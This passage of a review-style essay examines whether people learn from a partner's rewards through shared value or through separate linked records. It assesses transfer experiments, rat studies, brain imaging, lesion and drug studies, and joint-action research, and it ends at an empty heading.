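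In the screen experiment, 20 participants watched a recording of another player's screen, with sound. The researchers told them to learn which pictures led to which results. In the face experiment, 33 participants watched a silent video of an actress. She looked happy when she supposedly won the large prize and mildly frustrated when she won the small one. On the first trial she looked shocked, as if she had lost money, which the researchers hoped would make her more believable. Participants could see their own score throughout this stage, and it did not change, so they gained nothing from her winnings.

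To check that the actress's expressions were distinct enough, the researchers ran FaceReader, a program that classifies facial expressions, on the 20 clips. It correctly classified 19 of them as positive or negative. It classified the other, a happy clip, as slightly negative, apparently because she was looking down at her mouse and the program registered this as a frown. The result shows that her face contained the information participants needed, but not that they felt anything when they saw it.

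The experiments are a looser test of the 2016 network than they may seem, because every correct choice earned either a large or a small prize, whereas the network sorts pictures by whether a reward comes or fails to come. If the small prize is worth half as much as the large one, the illustrative settings from the sorting example give it a "reward expected" signal of 0.32 and an "omission expected" signal of practically zero, so nothing clearly prompts the second button. The network can explain transfer in this task only if people treat a small prize as a partial disappointment. The actress's frustrated look suggests that the researchers thought of it that way. Associative two-process theory in general doesn't need this assumption, because it allows any distinct outcome to have its own expectancy.

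### How much transfer there was

Gander and colleagues report one effect size for social transfer, 0.47, from the screen experiment. Participants who had watched another player did better with differential outcomes than in the control round. The average improvement was about half as large as its spread across participants, which is conventionally a medium effect.

The result is fragile, with only 20 participants. An effect of 0.47 corresponds to a t value of about 2.1, which is right at the usual two-sided significance threshold, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about zero to about 0.9. The researchers chose the sample size by assuming a much larger effect, based on the earlier meta-analysis of transfer in individuals.

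They then used the 0.47 to plan the face experiment, calculating that 29 participants would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that size. They added four in case some brain recordings went wrong. But an estimate that only just reaches significance in a small sample is likely to be too high. If the true effect were 0.3, 33 participants would give only about a 50 per cent chance of detecting it. The effect could also be smaller with the video, because participants could not see or hear the prize and had to work it out from an expression.

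Neither companion paper gives the size of the transfer effect in the face experiment or the average test scores in each round. Lowe and colleagues describe the 2020 study as the "first experimental validation" of their approach, but their methods paper does not show how well people chose when a face was their only cue. This omission matters because the screen experiment is the less interesting of the two. Its recording showed the same kinds of prizes, with the same kinds of sounds, that participants had earned a few minutes earlier, so someone who ignored the other player could have learned that the kettle goes with the sound of a slot machine paying out a lot of coins.

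### Why the control rounds beat chance

Participants also scored above 2.5 in the control rounds of both experiments, although they could not have learned which button to press from what they had watched. They probably learned during the test, since they heard after each choice whether it was correct.

This can raise scores by a surprising amount. The 20 test trials show each of the four pictures five times in random order. On average, about 3.2 different pictures turn up in the first five trials, and the other 1.8 trials repeat a picture that the participant has already had feedback on. Someone who transfers nothing, but remembers the feedback, gets half of the new pictures right by guessing and all of the repeats:

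(3.2 × 0.5) + 1.8 = 3.4

A score of 3.4 out of 5 in the differential outcomes round would therefore not be evidence of transfer. The fair comparison is with the control round, and the figure of 0.47 comes from that comparison. Feedback still makes the test less sensitive, because a quick learner would score 3.4 from feedback alone. Since the maximum score is 5, transfer could add at most 1.6 correct choices for that learner, rather than the 2.5 it could add to a score at chance.

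Counting only the first choice for each picture would remove most of this problem, but the published spreadsheets contain only totals for blocks of trials, so other researchers can't rescore the test this way. Showing all four pictures once in the first four trials would also help, though Lowe and colleagues point out that participants could then work out the last one or two by elimination. They suggest telling participants that they will get no feedback during the test, which would stop them learning but might also make them less motivated. They also suggest an extra test with four new pictures, to measure how fast participants learn without any transfer.

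The researchers counted four correct choices out of the last five as sufficient learning in the first stage. Participants make no choices in the second stage, so Lowe and colleagues recommend separately checking whether they learned which picture went with which prize. Without that check, if participants fail to transfer, researchers can't tell whether they failed to read the actress's face or failed to use what they learned from it.

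The main experiment also used only one actress, so how well people learned may have depended on how expressive she was. Lowe and colleagues say that ideally several people would play the part.

### What the brain recordings could add

The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp, to record participants' mu rhythm during the face experiment. The mu rhythm is a wave of 8 to 12 cycles per second over the brain areas that control movement. It weakens when people move and when they watch others move, and some researchers take this weakening, called mu suppression, as a sign that mirror neurons are active. If participants' mu rhythm weakened while they watched the actress, they might have been simulating her experience.

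Gander and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned whether mu suppression is a robust sign of mirror neuron activity. Alpha waves, which are strongest at the back of the head, can be mistaken for mu waves because they have the same frequency, and they weaken when people pay attention. A face may hold people's attention better than the moving shape that replaced the actress in the non-social rounds. The headset had eight electrodes, two of them over the movement areas, so it could do little to distinguish mu suppression from this effect of attention.

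Even undisputed mu suppression would be weak evidence about value. It would suggest that participants responded to the actress's movements, whereas the hypothesis is that her winnings affected the same value estimates as their own winnings did. Comparing her happy clips with her frustrated ones would be more relevant, but the published EEG data only distinguish rounds with her from rounds without her.

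The questionnaires may be more useful. After the task, participants rated how far they had shared the other player's emotions or goals. If shared feelings produce the transfer, participants who reported more shared feeling should have shown more transfer. Only the data from the face experiment allow this comparison, because a clerical error removed the participant numbers from the screen experiment's questionnaire file.

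### Sharing a smile or reading it

Even if a well-run version of the face experiment produced strong transfer, participants might not have shared the actress's pleasure. A participant could feel nothing and use the smile only as a signal, like a green light, thinking, "She's smiling, so that must be the large prize, and I press left for the large prize."

The experiments made the faces easy to decode. There were only two prizes to tell apart, and in the screen experiment the researchers had told participants to learn from what they saw. Rapid trials leave less time for reasoning, but a student could work out a rule as simple as "smile means large prize" in the first few trials and then apply it quickly.

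The frustrated face may even favour decoding. In the first stage, participants heard a mildly pleasant sound when they won the small prize and an unpleasant one when they made a mistake. A participant who caught the actress's frustration might connect it with her own mistakes as easily as with her own small wins. A participant who decoded the face would have less trouble, since the actress was happy about one of the two prizes and her frustration therefore had to indicate the other.

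Successful transfer would therefore count against completely separate, unlinked records, but it would not show that people have a single value system.

### Making the two come apart

An experiment could separate shared feeling from inference by giving the partner opposite interests. Suppose the prizes are a gold token, worth ten coins to the participant and one to her partner, and a silver token, worth one to her and ten to him. She knows what each token is worth to both of them. She first learns to press the left button for gold and the right for silver. She then watches his face, without seeing his tokens, and he smiles whenever a kettle appears.

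| What she does with his smile | What she expects after the kettle | Her first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Shares his pleasure | A good outcome, which for her means gold | Left |
| Works out which token he won | Silver | Right |
| Records it only as good for him | Nothing for herself | No preference |

In the Gothenburg experiments, sharing and inference both led to the left button, but here they lead to different buttons. The participants should also do a version in which both people prefer gold, to check that they can learn from the partner's face at all.

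People might do both at once, and the two tendencies could then cancel out and look like separate records. Researchers can get around this by changing how much participants share the partner's feelings and seeing whether their choices shift. Müllner-Huber, Anton-Boicuk and colleagues (2022), in *The causal role of affect sharing in driving vicarious fear learning*, used hypnosis to change this sharing. Their 39 participants watched someone react with distress to electric shocks that followed a particular colour. Each participant did this under two hypnotic suggestions, meant to change how strongly they shared the distress. They later saw the colour on their own while the researchers measured their skin conductance, which rises with fear.

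Researchers could use the same suggestions in the second stage of a transfer experiment. If feeling matters, participants who share less of the partner's feelings should shift away from the left button in the gold-and-silver task, even though they can still say which pictures made him smile. If participants only decode his expressions, the suggestions should make little difference, unless they also make participants look at him less.

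A clear preference for the left button would be good evidence that a partner's smile can act as a vicarious reward, but it couldn't rule out two linked records.

As of late 2026, no one seems to have run the gold-and-silver experiment or published an independent replication of the Gothenburg study. The nearest human parallel is *Social threat learning transfers to decision making in humans* (2019), which reports that what people learn about threats from others affects their own decisions. Most earlier work on socially learned fear had measured bodily arousal rather than choices. The 2019 finding makes it more plausible that learning from a partner's rewards also carries over to one's own choices, but the 2016 network does not cover threats.

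### A partner's sugar pellets

Experimenters can control what rats see, hear and eat, although rats can't report what they infer. *Vicarious reward unblocks associative learning about novel cues in male rats* describes an experiment with pairs of cagemates, one called the actor and the other the partner. The two rats were in separate compartments of a box, divided by a transparent wall with openings.

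Over 14 days, each actor learned that a certain cue, say a flashing light, brought it sugar pellets and that another, say a steady light, did not. The researchers then added two sounds. When the first sound came with the flashing light, both rats got pellets. When the second sound did, only the actor got any. On other trials the second sound came with the steady light, and neither rat got any. The flashing light already fully predicted the actor's own reward, so blocking should have prevented the actor from learning about either sound. Finally, each actor heard the sounds alone, without any pellets, and the researchers measured how much of the first ten seconds it spent with its head in the food cup. (For half the actors, sounds and lights had the opposite roles.)

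The 20 actors spent more time there after the sound that had meant food for the partner. The difference was 10.8 percentage points (p = 0.003, effect size 0.60). In a control group of 16, an opaque wall separated half of the actors from the partner, and for the other half the extra pellets fell into an empty compartment. The difference in the control group was 3.7 points and not significant.

A falling pellet also makes a noise, which the actors had learned to associate with food. When both rats were fed, two pellets fell instead of one. To deal with this, the researchers accustomed some of the actors to the sound of a second dispenser from the beginning. The subgroups are most informative when compared with others that had heard the same thing. These figures cover the first six test trials:

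| Sound of a second pellet | Partner | Actors | Difference between the cues, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Visible | 8 | 24.8 |
| New | Behind an opaque wall | 8 | −0.2 |
| Familiar | Visible | 12 | 9.7 |
| Familiar | Absent | 8 | 5.5 |

The upper two rows are good evidence that contact with the partner mattered, though each group was small. The lower two are much weaker evidence. The effect was significant with a visible partner (9.7) and not with an empty compartment (5.5), but the difference of about four points is well within the margin of error for groups of this size.

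*eLife* rejected the first version of *Vicarious reward unblocks associative learning about novel cues in male rats* and published the reviews with the final version. One reviewer objected that the researchers had not shown blocking, so it made little sense to say that the partner's reward had undone it. The reviewer also pointed out that anything that made the actor more attentive or aroused could have led it to connect the sound with its own pellets, and asked for the empty-compartment control, which the first version lacked.

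The researchers replied that the actors had responded to the supposedly blocked cue about as little as to a cue that had never come with food. The difference was 3.7 points in the main group and was not significant in any group. They acknowledged that the actors responded somewhat more to the blocked cue in early trials, perhaps because the actors had seen the partner go to its food cup and taken this as a sign that it was being fed. The researchers also added the empty compartment and a group with unequal rewards, and the reviewers were satisfied.

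I think the reply answers only part of the objection. It shows that the actors learned little about the blocked cue, but not that earlier training was the reason, since the cue might have been hard to learn about in four days anyway. The usual test is to train another group on the combined cues from the start, without the first 14 days, and see whether those rats learn more. The comparison between the two added cues also has a weakness. The cue for the partner's food always came with food for the actor, and the blocked cue only half the time, so the actors had a reason to respond less to the blocked cue even if they ignored the partner. The actors behind the opaque wall had the same schedule and showed no difference, so this imbalance probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but it may account for some of the 5.5 points with the empty compartment.

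The reviewer's point about attention is harder to dismiss, and the group with unequal rewards strengthens it. In that group, one cue meant pellets for the partner and none for the actor. The 16 actors learned nothing about it, with a difference of 0.5 points. The researchers suggest that rats dislike getting less than a partner, and that this cancelled out the vicarious reward. They may be right, since other experiments have found such a dislike in rats. But if the partner's meal only draws the actor's attention to a cue, no such dislike is needed to explain the result, because the actor had no pellets of its own to connect with the cue.

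The experiment also didn't test choice. A rat that puts its head in the food cup expects food, but it hasn't chosen between two responses as the Gothenburg students did. The researchers think rats would probably prefer the cue linked to the partner's food if they had to choose, but they leave testing this to a future experiment.

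## Does the brain use the same signals for self and other?

People's choices can't show whether they have one value system or two linked ones, because both would produce the same transfer, but brain measurements might. Lowe and colleagues propose that a partner's coin acts like a coin of the observer's own. If so, the partner's unexpected win should produce a prediction error in the same circuit as the observer's own unexpected win, and with the same sign. The sign matters because an area that becomes more active when the observer wins and less active when the partner wins responds to both outcomes but doesn't treat the partner's win as a reward.

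In some experiments, participants watch another person's choices and outcomes, much as in the second stage of a transfer experiment. In others, participants make choices whose outcomes go to another person. Most recent evidence comes from people choosing for someone else, although watching is closer to what Lowe and colleagues had in mind.

### Watching another player's outcomes

In *Neural mechanisms of observational learning*, Burke, Tobler and colleagues (2010) scanned 21 people while they learned which of two abstract patterns was better. The better pattern gave a good result 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. In some sessions a good result was winning 10 points, and in others it was not losing 10. On each trial another player, who was working with the researchers, chose first between the same two patterns. Depending on the trial, participants saw nothing useful, only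 the player's choice, or the choice and its outcome.

Participants made better choices when they saw more of the other player's choices and outcomes. They also copied selectively, picking the same pattern as the other player on 66 per cent of trials when they saw only that player's choice, but on 41 per cent when they also saw the outcome.

In Burke and colleagues' model, the other player's outcome produces an observed prediction error, which corrects the participant's own expectation of that pattern. The model uses a single record for both people, unlike Suzuki and colleagues' model.

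Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the observed error. Suzuki and colleagues later found their simulated reward error in the same area, so this part of the result supports the shared-system view. But the view doesn't predict the response in the ventral striatum, which became more active when participants' own outcomes were better than expected and less active when the other player's were. When the other player's outcomes were worse than expected, it responded as it should to a reward.

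Burke and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt rivalry, since other studies have found activity in the ventral striatum when a competitor loses. They are cautious because the other player's results did not affect what participants could earn, and nobody had presented the task as a contest. The experiment also had no trials without another player, so seeing the same choices and outcomes from a computer might have produced the same activity.

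The ventromedial result is also weaker than the result for participants' own errors. The striatal response to their own errors was significant in a search of the whole brain, whereas the response to observed errors was significant only when the researchers restricted the search to the area where they expected it. Even if the result holds, it can be explained without vicarious pleasure, because participants were about to choose between the same two patterns and could use the other player's outcome as information.

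People can also learn from their own rewards and from several other people at once. *A brain network supporting social influences in human decision-making* (2020), by Zhang and Gläscher, describes a game with 185 participants, 39 of whom played in a scanner. The values they learned from their own experience correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and those they learned by observing others correlated with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Both areas worked together with the right temporoparietal junction, and this joint activity was related to a signal in the putamen, part of the striatum, for prediction errors about the social information.

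This is good evidence that the brain can keep two estimates separate by source. Participants used both estimates to choose for themselves, so it doesn't show that the brain records what other people want. The two estimates also influenced each other, so a network with separate but linked values describes the result better than two isolated systems.

Watching how others react to someone's pain can change how strongly the observer empathizes with it. In *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, participants observed people who responded with high or low empathy. Prediction errors about these responses correlated with activity in the left temporoparietal junction. The learning changed how this area communicated with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and with the anterior insula, a fold of cortex that responds to pain in oneself and others. It also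 changed the insula's response to other people's pain. An error signal in one area can therefore alter how another area responds to the same event, which is hard to reconcile with a simple choice between one shared circuit and two separate ones for self and other.

### Choosing for someone else

Patricia Lockwood and colleagues published the best-known evidence for separate signals in 2016. Their 31 participants learned which symbols won points, which became money for the participant in some blocks, for another person in others, and for nobody in the rest. Participants learned faster for themselves, with a large effect on learning rate (0.87). Prediction errors correlated with activity in the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a small area at the lower front of the cingulate, only when participants were learning for the other person. More empathic people learned faster for others, and this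 area responded more selectively in them.

The blocks in which nobody gained are an important control, since people can learn to win points just because winning is the object of the game. Few other studies include such blocks. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), 124 healthy adults did the same kind of task. They chose the better symbol most often for themselves, and about as often for another person as for nobody. If a scan shows that the same area responds when people win points for themselves and for someone else, the area may simply be responding to a correct choice.

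In a study of young people, Westhoff, Blankenstein and colleagues (2021) linked errors about other people to a larger area next to the subgenual area, rather than to the subgenual area itself (*Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning*).

The largest scanning study of learning for others, *When implicit prosociality trumps selfishness* (Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues, 2020), suggests that the signals for self and other overlap. In the study, 96 young men chose between two symbols, one with a 30 per cent chance of a painful electric shock and the other with 70 per cent. Participants received the shocks themselves in half of the blocks, and in the rest they believed that the shocks went to a man sitting next to the scanner, whose photograph showed a pained or neutral expression.

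The men chose slightly better for the other man than for themselves. According to the researchers' model, they learned equally fast for both but followed what they had learned more consistently when someone else would suffer. The slope of the model's choice rule, which measures this consistency, was 5.5 for the other man and 4.7 for themselves. If one symbol was better by 0.3, a participant would choose it 84 per cent of the time for the other man and 81 per cent for himself. The men may have cared more about the difference between the symbols when choosing for the other man, or they may have been less willing to experiment with another person's hand. They also knew that he could see the results, so some may have been protecting their reputation.

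During these choices, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much better the chosen symbol was than the other one. Lengersdorff and colleagues found no area where this signal differed on average between choices for self and for other. When participants chose for the other man, however, the ventromedial area was more strongly coupled with the right temporoparietal junction. In Ruff and Fehr's description of the shared-system view, one area likewise computes value while another supplies information about the person concerned.

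The sample was large enough to make a big difference between the signals unlikely, but finding no difference doesn't show that they are identical. The researchers note that the ventromedial area can switch between one's own values and someone else's, and an average over many trials would hide this.

Lengersdorff and colleagues' results are also more compatible with the 2016 study than they seem. The overlap concerns decision value when participants choose, whereas the 2016 finding concerns prediction errors once the outcome is known. Lengersdorff and colleagues did find differences between self and other when they looked at outcomes. Prediction errors produced more activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal and right orbitofrontal cortex when participants were learning for the other man. Learning that a painful shock was coming activated the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex in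 both conditions, but more strongly when the participant was about to receive the shock himself. The brain could well use separate prediction errors to learn about two people and still compare the options in the same region.

People may also use the same learning mechanism for themselves and others but put less effort into it for others. *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality*, published in 2026, compared model-free learning with model-based learning, which adds a mental map of the task. When participants decided for someone else, they relied on model-free values as much as they did for themselves, but updated them more slowly. They also used the map less, and the study suggests that people may be less willing to think ahead for someone else. These differences were smaller in more prosocial participants.

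*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* also reports a shift toward model-free learning, but gives an explanation more favorable to the learner. Harming people is nearly always wrong, so it may be useful to avoid it by habit rather than work out the consequences each time. Both explanations may be right, since the earlier one concerns rewards and this one concerns harm. Either way, a lower learning rate or a preference for habit doesn't require a separate value system.

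### Money for oneself and shocks for someone else

Outside the laboratory, one action often affects two people. When two people carry a table, one may put his end down to rest his arms and jolt the other's wrists. Researchers have recently reached conflicting conclusions about how people learn from such joint outcomes.

Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict*, tested 79 people online and 27 in their laboratory. Participants chose between two symbols. One usually brought them more money but gave another person a painful shock, and the other usually brought them less money and gave the other person a painless one. Each outcome followed this pattern 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other outcome. Participants had to tell from a video of the recipient's face whether the shock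 had hurt. (The videos were recordings, and nobody received any shocks during the task.)

Of the online participants, 29 were considerate (they consistently protected the other person), 24 consistently preferred the lucrative symbol, and 26 showed no clear preference.

A participant might store one overall value for each symbol, or she might keep separate expectations of the money and the shocks. Suppose that *w* is the weight she gives to her own money and 1 − *w* the weight she gives to the other person's shocks. Good outcomes count as +1 and bad ones as −1. With one overall value, she learns like this:

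V ← V + α(w · r_self + (1 − w) · r_other − V)

With separate expectations, she learns like this and chooses by the sum of the two:

V_self ← V_self + α(w · r_self − V_self)

V_other ← V_other + α((1 − w) · r_other − V_other)

Adding the last two lines gives the first, so if the learning rates are equal, both methods produce identical choices. Fornari and colleagues therefore expected their models to fit the ordinary trials about equally well, and they did.

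To tell the models apart, the researchers used a method from animal research. After ten trials, they told participants that there would be either no more money or no more shocks. They then looked at the eleventh choice, which participants made before seeing any new outcome. Someone with separate expectations for each outcome can ignore the one that no longer matters, while someone who remembers only that a symbol was good overall has no reason to change their choice.

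Fornari and colleagues also considered a third model, in which people keep unweighted expectations and apply their preferences only when they choose. The table shows what each model predicts for a considerate participant (*w* = 0.1) who has learned the odds perfectly and then hears that there will be no more shocks. The slope of the choice rule is 1.5.

| How she stores value | Considerate choices before | Considerate choices after |
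|---|---|---|
| One overall value | 81% | 81% |
| Separate expectations, weighted during learning | 81% | 46% |
| Separate expectations, weighted only when choosing | 81% | 14% |

The real participants' choices matched the pattern in the middle row. Considerate participants chose the considerate symbol about 80 per cent of the time at first, but slightly less than half the time after their preferred outcome was withdrawn. Those who preferred money changed in a similar way when the money stopped. Withdrawing the outcome they cared less about made no difference. People didn't simply start guessing whenever they lost their preferred outcome, because their choices showed no comparable change in blocks where the same symbol was better for both people.

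The participants' estimates fit this result. When Fornari and colleagues asked how likely each symbol was to bring a high payment or a painful shock, every group had learned something about both. But considerate participants distinguished the symbols better by the chance of a shock than by the chance of a high payment, and those who preferred money did the reverse.

The evidence against a single overall value is stronger than the evidence about when people apply their preferences. The third model fails partly because Fornari and colleagues assumed that participants would stop weighting an outcome once it no longer competed with another. If a considerate participant still gave money a weight of 0.1, the third model would predict almost the same choices as the second.

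Rhoads, Gan and colleagues (2025) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Neurocomputational basis of learning when choices simultaneously affect both oneself and others*. In three pre-registered studies, people learned from choices that could help both themselves and another person, harm both, or help one and harm the other. A model in which participants combined information about both people into an integrated value described their learning better than one in which they simulated how the other person valued the choices.

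But Fornari and colleagues reject the idea that people forget which part of a symbol's value came from money and which from shocks, whereas Rhoads and colleagues reject the idea that people learn by simulating the other person's point of view. Fornari and colleagues' best model doesn't include such a simulation either. Its V_other is how much the shocks matter to the participant, so it will be near zero for someone who doesn't care about the recipient, however much the shocks hurt the recipient. Neither study supports a separate record of the partner's values like the one Suzuki and colleagues described.

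In Rhoads and colleagues' integrated model, people combine outcomes for self and other in one expected value, but they update it with different prediction errors depending on whether the outcome is good or bad and whom it affects. The model therefore still distinguishes self from other during learning. On ordinary trials, such a model can be very hard to tell apart from one that keeps two expectations and adds them when choosing.

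Differences between the tasks may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Fornari and colleagues repeatedly withdrew outcomes from their online participants and asked them to report the probabilities of money and shocks, which gave them good reasons to track the two separately. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that participants who had adapted to the task would have done even better with unweighted expectations. They suggest withdrawing an outcome only once per person, in a large sample. Doing this in all four of Rhoads and colleagues' situations would directly test whether an integrated value still contains separate parts.

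Fornari and colleagues' result is also hard to interpret as evidence about self and other, because the participant always received the money and the other person always received the shocks. People may track money and pain separately, whoever gets them. Similarly, someone choosing a restaurant can track food quality and price separately, and change her mind when a friend offers to pay, without having a separate system for other people. The study lacked a control condition in which the participant received both the money and the shocks.

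Fornari and colleagues scanned the brains of 25 of their laboratory participants. Errors in predicting money and errors in predicting shocks correlated with activity in largely different areas. However, a pattern of activity that usually accompanies rewards appeared both when participants received more money than expected and when the other person received a milder shock than expected. This is some of the best evidence in these studies that another person's good outcome can act like a reward. But participants had chosen the symbol themselves, so they may have been relieved that they hadn't hurt anyone, rather than sharing the other person's relief.

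A network that responds to the sight of pain carried the shock errors about equally in people who protected the other person and people who took the money. But the signal in the lower part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was stronger in people who gave the shocks more weight. Perhaps people who take the money still learn well from the other person's face, and their preferences affect only how the brain values the outcome. The study had 25 participants, so it could detect only strong relationships between brain activity and preferences.

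### Shared areas and shared neurons

Even when activity for self and other clearly overlaps in a scan, the signals could come from separate neurons lying side by side. Lengersdorff and colleagues measured activity in 2-millimetre cubes, and a cube of cortex that size holds well over a hundred thousand neurons.

Gueguen and colleagues note that in monkeys, individual neurons in the lower part of the ventromedial area respond mostly to rewards and those in the upper part mostly to punishments. The large patches of activity in human scans may therefore blend several signals, possibly including separate ones for self and other.

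Researchers can look for shared neurons using repetition suppression, the tendency of neurons to respond less when they repeat the same processing. If valuing an offer for a partner reduces the response to valuing one for oneself immediately afterwards, the two tasks probably involve some of the same neurons. *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability* used this method with people who learned to choose for a partner between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later.

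The experiment compared suppression before and after learning. If the brain represents an offer's value the same way whoever it is for, suppression between self and partner should increase as their preferences become more alike. If people start from their own values and gradually build a separate representation of the partner, suppression should decrease. Learning about the partner changed activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, and the change predicted how far people's own preferences shifted. This suggests that neurons involved in a person's own choices take part in learning someone else's. But the method is indirect, since a neuron may respond less only because its input cells have become less active.

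Single-neuron recordings in monkeys have found cells in the dorsomedial frontal cortex that encode a partner's errors, which is better evidence for specialised cells than any human brain scan can provide. But specialised cells don't imply a special method of learning. Burke and colleagues found correlates of three prediction errors (about one's own outcome, the other player's outcome and the other player's choice) in three different brain regions, although the same kind of subtraction produces all three.

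Lowe and colleagues' hypothesis also requires the partner's outcome to change the observer's own expectations. Neurons in separate areas could produce this change if they are linked, while two sets of neurons in the same cube might never communicate.

### When part of the brain is damaged

Brain scans show which areas are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them. Gueguen and colleagues tested this by comparing their healthy participants with 28 patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and 21 who had damage elsewhere. Everyone did 48 trials of learning to win points for themselves, 48 for another person and 48 for nobody.

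The patients with ventromedial damage still learned to choose the better symbol more often than chance when they played for themselves or for nobody. But when they played for another person, they chose it only 57 per cent of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. Both comparison groups learned at least as well for another person as for nobody.

The patients did worse when playing for an anonymous stranger than when playing for nobody. Indifference to the stranger should have made the two about the same, so it doesn't seem to explain the result. The patients also learned more from disappointing results for the stranger than from those for themselves, and less from good results for the stranger than from those for nobody.

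Ventromedial damage also affected learning for oneself. Healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere chose better for themselves than for nobody, but patients with ventromedial damage did about equally well in both cases. So the area seems to help people learn both for themselves and for others, although the damage affected the two differently.

Gueguen and colleagues then looked at where the 49 patients had damage. Patients with damage to the subgenual cingulate learned more slowly from good results for another person than from good results for themselves or for nobody. This region had also responded selectively in the 2016 scanning study. The wider ventromedial area therefore matters for both people's rewards, while a small part of it matters more for other people's. Whether this counts as one system or two depends partly on how large an area is being considered.

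The researchers could map effects only where at least five patients had damage, which excluded most of the brain outside the ventromedial area. A region such as the temporoparietal junction could be just as important for learning about other people without showing up in this analysis.

*Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* reports further differences within the area. In a task where people could squeeze harder to earn rewards, 25 patients with ventromedial damage put less effort into earning rewards for others than 15 patients with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people did. Damage near the midline made patients less helpful, but damage further to the side made them more helpful than patients whose damage lay elsewhere. A scan that averaged over the whole area could miss both effects.

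*Anterior cingulate cortex* (Lockwood, O'Nell and Apps, 2020) discusses an experiment in which Basile and colleagues removed the anterior cingulate cortex from monkeys. The monkeys could no longer learn new actions that benefited others, but they still performed the helpful actions they had learned before. A person with similar damage might still hold a door open for a partner carrying a table, but fail to learn that the partner prefers to go through it backwards.

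### A dopamine drug and two sources of information

Dopamine drugs allow a different test. If people use one dopamine-dependent mechanism to learn from their own experience and from others, a drug that disturbs it should affect both kinds of learning. Some earlier studies linked social learning to dopamine-rich brain areas, while others linked it to different areas. Rybicki, Sowden and colleagues (2022), in *Dopaminergic challenge dissociates learning from primary versus secondary sources of information*, noticed that the studies which found different areas had usually presented social information as an extra. Participants in those studies mainly learned which of two boxes paid out, and could also take advice into account.

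Rybicki and colleagues therefore made social information the extra source for one group and the main source for the other. The first group chose between a large blue box and a large green one, while a thin red frame showed which box a majority of four earlier players had picked. The second group saw the earlier players' pick as a large red box, with the blue and green shown only as thin frames. They decided whether to go along with the earlier players, and then saw a tick or a cross.

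Of the 43 participants, 31 completed both days with better-than-chance accuracy. On one day they took haloperidol, which blocks a type of dopamine receptor, and on the other a placebo. Neither they nor the researchers knew which they were taking on a given day.

Haloperidol slowed learning from the main source and had no significant effect on learning from the extra one. Its effect did not detectably differ between social and non-social main sources, and a Bayesian analysis gave moderate evidence, about 7.5 to 1, that there was no difference. In an earlier experiment by the same group, methylphenidate affected what people learned from their own experience, which was always the main source, but not what they learned from an extra source, whether this was advice from people or the result of rigged roulette wheels.

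These experiments suggest another explanation for some of the apparent evidence for separate systems. Rybicki and colleagues place the study by Zhang and Gläscher among those in which social information was the secondary source. The difference between the ventromedial and anterior cingulate areas in that study might therefore have more to do with following two sources at once than with one of them being social. Replacing the other players with an equally secondary non-social source could test this.

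Haloperidol slowed participants' learning but didn't affect their accuracy, because it brought their learning rates closer to the best value for the task. On the placebo, they changed their estimates more than was ideal after each result from the main source.

The result fits the informational view best. Participants learned whether to trust a group's choices, and nobody in the group won or lost anything while they watched. Haloperidol might have a different effect on someone who learns from a partner's pleasure. Researchers could test this by giving the drug to people in the second stage of a transfer experiment, when a partner's smile is the only sign that a coin has arrived, and comparing how fast they learn from the smile with how fast they learn from their own coins.

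## Does coordination need shared value?

Most of the experiments so far measured what people learn from each other in tasks that required no coordination. Two people can carry a table safely without paying attention to each other's feelings, and sharing each other's pleasures doesn't guarantee that they won't drop it. Coordination does depend on shared value in the sense that both carriers have to want the table to get through the door. Lowe and colleagues make the stronger claim that a carrier who picks up how good or bad things look to her partner needs to monitor his movements less. Several other accounts explain coordination without this mechanism.

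### Knowing the partner's task

People can coordinate closely without any sign of how their partner feels. In a review of joint action, Vesper, Abramova and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment in which pairs of people had to jump forward different distances and land at the same time. They could neither see nor hear each other, but each knew how far the other had to jump, which was enough for them to predict each other's timing and adjust their own jumps. Coordination therefore doesn't strictly need facial expressions or other signals of value, at least when partners know each other's tasks, though such signals may still help.

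People seem to keep track of a partner's task even when they have no reason to. The first evidence came from the Simon task, in which someone might press a left key for red shapes and a right key for green ones. The shapes appear on either side of the screen, and people respond faster when a shape is on the same side as the correct key, even though its position is irrelevant. In *Representing others' actions* (2003), Sebanz, Knoblich and Prinz split this task between two people, so that each had one key and responded to one kind of stimulus. Position affected response times about as much as when one person used both keys, but it had no effect when participants did their half of the task alone.

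Sebanz and colleagues concluded that people represent another person's actions in much the same way as their own. Sebanz, Knoblich and colleagues later recorded brain activity during a similar task. Stimuli that referred to the partner's action slowed participants down and produced a response at the front of the scalp like the one to stimuli that referred to the participants' own action.

In *The joint flanker effect*, Atmaca, Sebanz and Knoblich (2011) tested whether this also happens with arbitrary rules unrelated to left and right. Participants saw five letters and responded only to the middle one. One person pressed a key for H or K, and the other for S or C. The surrounding letters, called flankers, could belong to the participant's own task (HHKHH), to the partner's (SSHSS) or to neither (UUHUU).

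| Flankers | Two people, one key each | One person, both keys |
|---|---|---|
| Same letter as the target | 403 ms | 611 ms |
| Other letter with the same response | 415 ms | 640 ms |
| Letter with no response | 426 ms | 628 ms |
| Letter with the other response | 460 ms | 697 ms |

In the joint task, the partner's letters slowed participants by 34 milliseconds compared with neutral letters, about half the delay for people who used both keys themselves. Some slowing is also likely when a person does half the task alone, because she has learned not to respond to S and C. But the partner's letters slowed the 32 participants more when the partner was there. The effect also appeared when participants only believed they had a partner.

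### Is the effect social?

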